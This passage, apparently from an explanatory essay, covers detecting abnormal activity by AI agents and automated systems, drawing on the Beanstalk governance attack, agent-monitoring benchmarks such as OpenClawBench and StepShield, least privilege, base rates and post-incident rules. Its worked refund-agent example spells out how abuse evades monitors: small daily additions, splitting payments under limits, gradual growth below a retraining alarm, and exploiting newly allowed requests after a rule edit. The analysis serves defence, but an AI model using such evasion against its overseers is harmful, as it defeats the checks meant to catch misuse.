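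Stephens argues that takeovers of this kind were still largely undocumented when Beanstalk launched, and that nobody writes a test for such an attack without first imagining it. The Maker paper weakens the first argument. So does TechTarget's *Cryptocurrency theft leaves Beanstalk Farms future in doubt*, which reports that the founders had received a warning about a flash-loan attack, looked into it and decided there was nothing to fear. One of them said the flaw was "not technically hard to fix". This account is hard to reconcile with the team's description of a "previously-unknown issue". The second argument is stronger because, although the property was short and the idea was in print, someone at Beanstalk had to see that it applied to the emergency procedure.

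Expert review often misses the same kind of behaviour. Feichtinger and colleagues found that 14 of 28 real incidents involved control of voting tokens and nine involved flaws in code or protocols, while almost all the problems that audits uncovered were flaws in code or protocols. Beanstalk had passed an audit. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the auditor said the exploited code differed from the code it had examined, and the developers disputed the auditor's account.

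### Ways to notice unusual conduct

Statistical detectors compare new activity with a baseline, a description of what is normal. If the refund agent usually issues about 12 refunds a day, independently of one another, the daily count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, so 1,000 refunds in one night would be obvious. A thief could instead add three a day, which is less than one standard deviation, and reach 1,000 in 11 months. A detector that adds up a month of activity would find an excess of 90 refunds against a standard deviation of $\sqrt{360} \approx 19$, but this is strong evidence only if the rate of legitimate refunds has stayed at 12 a day.

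Language models can read logs for oddities that a count would miss. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared two of them with two conventional monitoring tools on 51 abnormal and 24 normal scenarios from security logs:

| Detector | Anomalies found (of 51) | False alarms (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 0 |

The models found far more. The false-alarm figures are much less certain, because a model that raised no false alarms in 24 scenarios could still have a true rate of nearly 12%.

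Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, recorded AI agents doing tasks with known answers. Of 31,135 runs that completed the task correctly, 9.33% contained abnormal conduct, such as writing data before resolving an ambiguity or continuing after an error. Models without special training flagged 42% to 50% of the test runs, although only 14.8% were labelled anomalous. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained on the labels flagged 18.2% and caught 81% of the anomalous runs, so about a third of its alerts were false. The labels matched human judgement in 280 of 300 runs. Results for other detectors vary widely. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one that flagged 66.7% of harmless activity and another that performed well but needed labelled templates for each scenario.

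A second method compares the permissions an agent has with those it uses. The gap is usually large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which users and programs used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Removing unused permissions limits what an attacker can do with a stolen account, and the first use of a long-idle permission is worth an alert. But some permissions are rarely used and still needed, such as the right to restore a backup, and these belong in a floor of permissions that are always kept. The comparison would also miss the refund spree, because the agent used a permission it uses every day.

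Software can also derive rules from the log. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) defines policy mining as the search for the smallest set of rules that covers every permitted request in a log and none of the refused ones. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard. If the candidates include the right rules, the usual shortcut returns at most $1 + \ln m$ times as many rules as necessary for $m$ permitted requests, or at most about 15 times as many for a million requests. An organisation can compare the mined rules with its written ones and investigate the differences. However, the method treats every permitted request as correct, so if the log includes 1,000 fraudulent refunds that the system permitted, the mined rules will permit them too. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) repeats an older warning that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy and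 that people have to revise the result.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, derived limits on transactions from the histories of 42 blockchain programs that had suffered 27 different attacks. In the 2020 attack on Harvest Finance, a single transaction deposited and withdrew money three times and used more computation than any before it. It was also the first in which another program, instead of a person's account, made a withdrawal. A limit that barred such withdrawals would have blocked the attack without affecting any earlier customer. The best single type of limit blocked 18 of the 27 attacks, and combinations blocked up to 23. A combination that blocked about 74% of the attacks had a false-alarm rate of 0.28%.

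Honest users stopped by one of the guards on amounts could usually get past it by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. Splitting was less useful to the attackers, many of whom relied on doing everything in one transaction. The refund agent doesn't need to do everything in one transaction, so it could pay out $99,000 as a thousand refunds of $99, each under a limit on refund size.

People can bring in facts that no log contains, such as the recalled kettle, but they can also notice something unusual and fail to act on it. Beanstalk's founders saw the attacker's proposals the day before the theft. They had known about every earlier proposal in advance, and the donation to Ukraine struck them as odd. "Frankly we didn't think much of it," one of them said afterwards, according to TechTarget.

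### Ten abnormal events in a million

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 events are abnormal, and that a detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. With $b$ for the share of abnormal events, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{db}{db + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.00001}{0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.1\%.$$

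At five minutes per alert, reviewers would spend more than 830 hours finding ten events. A perfect detection rate would barely change this. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

Test collections usually contain far more anomalies than this. In *MAADBench* (2026), 19.68% of the 17,180 labelled actions by teams of AI agents are abnormal. At that rate, 96% of the same detector's alerts would be true. *StepShield* (2026) calculates this share for its own test set, where 8.1% of agent runs are rogue. About 60% of the alerts from its best detector, a language model acting as judge, were true. A detector that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so only 8.9% of its alerts were true.

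The next table applies the measured rates to a million events, ten of them abnormal. The studies counted different things (agent runs, log scenarios and blockchain transactions), so the table shows the scale of the problem but doesn't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 99% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| Model judge in *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 10 | 56,000 |
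| Llama in *From Noise to Signal* | 88.2% | 8.3% | 9 | 83,000 |
| Combined guards of Chen and colleagues | 74.1% | 0.28% | 7 | 2,800 |

Scoring larger units reduces false alerts. If the shop has 20 refund agents and scores each agent's whole day instead of each refund, a month contains 600 agent-days, and a 1% false-alarm rate produces about six false alerts. The spree would appear as one highly unusual day, but the day's total would hide a single stolen refund. A second detector that checked only the first one's alerts would cut 10,000 false alerts to about 100 if it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, but detectors trained on the same logs are unlikely to be that independent.

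The number of false alerts an organisation can tolerate also depends on what happens after an alert. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a false alarm takes a security analyst a few minutes to handle, but that a notice users must acknowledge interrupts people who did nothing wrong. Reviewers who have repeatedly dismissed false alerts may well dismiss a real one too.

### Turning an incident into a rule

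Arguably, a statistical detector has to catch each abnormal pattern only once. After the shop discovers the refund spree, it can limit each agent to 50 unapproved refunds a day and prove that no sequence of requests exceeds the limit.

Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, provide good evidence for this. For each of 28 real attacks on Ethereum programs, they added a condition to the program's code that cancels any transaction that violates it. When they replayed the attacks, the new conditions blocked all 28. They also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions, of which 98.3% had the same outcome as before and 1.4% changed because of the new conditions. The attacks fell into only eight families, such as price manipulation and faulty bookkeeping, so a rule written after one incident may well stop a similar attack elsewhere.

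But the two researchers who wrote those conditions knew how each attack had worked. They worked independently for up to eight hours per case and could consult incident reports and working attack code. Three automated tools that generate such conditions recovered only 2 of the 28 between them. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that people can write a rule after an incident than that they can write one beforehand. The 1.4% also matters, because a rule that changes an honest transaction does more harm than an alert that somebody can dismiss. Replaying recorded requests before a rule takes effect, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend, shows which past decisions it would change.

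A proof about the new rule covers the pattern that the rule describes. The shop's 20 agents normally issue about 240 refunds a day in total, and a thief who wants 1,000 fraudulent ones can adapt to each new limit:

| New rule | What the thief can do next |
|---|---|
| At most 50 unapproved refunds per agent per day | Have all 20 agents issue 25 extra refunds each, for two days |
| At most 300 unapproved refunds per day in total | Add 50 a day for 20 days |
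| A monthly limit on the value of unapproved refunds | Issue gift cards instead |

Each rule still helps because the thief needs more agents or more time, and both give detectors a better chance. Rules that limit the damage also stay useful longer than rules that describe a method. A monthly cap on the total value that leaves the shop without approval would cover gift cards and schemes that nobody has thought of yet, although a busy holiday season might also reach the cap.

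Attacks on voting systems have developed in a similar way. Fixing each voter's power before the vote opens defeats a flash loan, but not an attacker who buys tokens in time. Feichtinger and colleagues describe such an attempt on Indexed Finance in November 2023. Within ten hours, an attacker bought tokens, submitted a proposal to take over the project's remaining funds, voted for it and sold the tokens. Other members narrowly outvoted the attacker. In the organisations Feichtinger and colleagues studied, only about 5% of all tokens took part in an average vote, so a buyer may not need many. A rule about when voters acquired their tokens also does not address attacks like the one on another project, Tornado Cash. The attacker copied an earlier approved proposal almost exactly but added a hidden function that allowed the code to be replaced after the vote.

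### When rule changes move the baseline

Detectors learn what is normal from behaviour under the rules in force when their training data was collected. If a model changes those rules, honest behaviour changes too. Suppose it raises the shop's approval limit from $100 to $200. Refunds of $150 that used to wait for a manager now go straight through, and a detector trained on the previous month reports a surge in unapproved refunds. If the model lowers the limit to $50 instead, staff may start to split an $80 refund into two of $40, just as a thief would to avoid approval.

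Harvest Finance's history includes legitimate outliers of this kind. Chen and colleagues found that one early transaction with unusually heavy computation came from the project's own team, which was moving old accounts to a new system. They note that mined limits would be more accurate if a program's maintainers could identify a stable period to learn from. A detector that needs a month of data under unchanged rules may never get it if a model adjusts the rules every day.

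A detector that is retrained after every change can miss abuse that grows gradually. Suppose it relearns the normal rate each week and raises an alarm only if refunds grow by more than 50%. A thief who starts from 12 refunds a day and increases the rate by 40% a week passes 1,000 a day after 14 weeks without an alarm. Rule edits can drift in the same way when software compares each version only with the previous one. In both cases a fixed reference helps, such as an absolute limit that retraining can't change. The risk grows if the model also learns its rules from past activity, as VEPA does from labelled events, because abuse that nobody has labelled as wrong can then influence both the baseline and the rules.

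Good records make it easier to tell the changes from abuse. The system of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues attaches an identifier for the exact rule set to every decision, so analysts can compare conduct under the same rules. A solver can also give the detector a description of the requests that an edit newly allows, $S_{\text{new}} \setminus S_{\text{old}}$. The detector could then account for a rise in those requests and keep its old baseline for the others, although an edit can affect them too. The newly allowed requests have no history, so an attacker who uses them in the first days after the edit has the best chance of going unnoticed.
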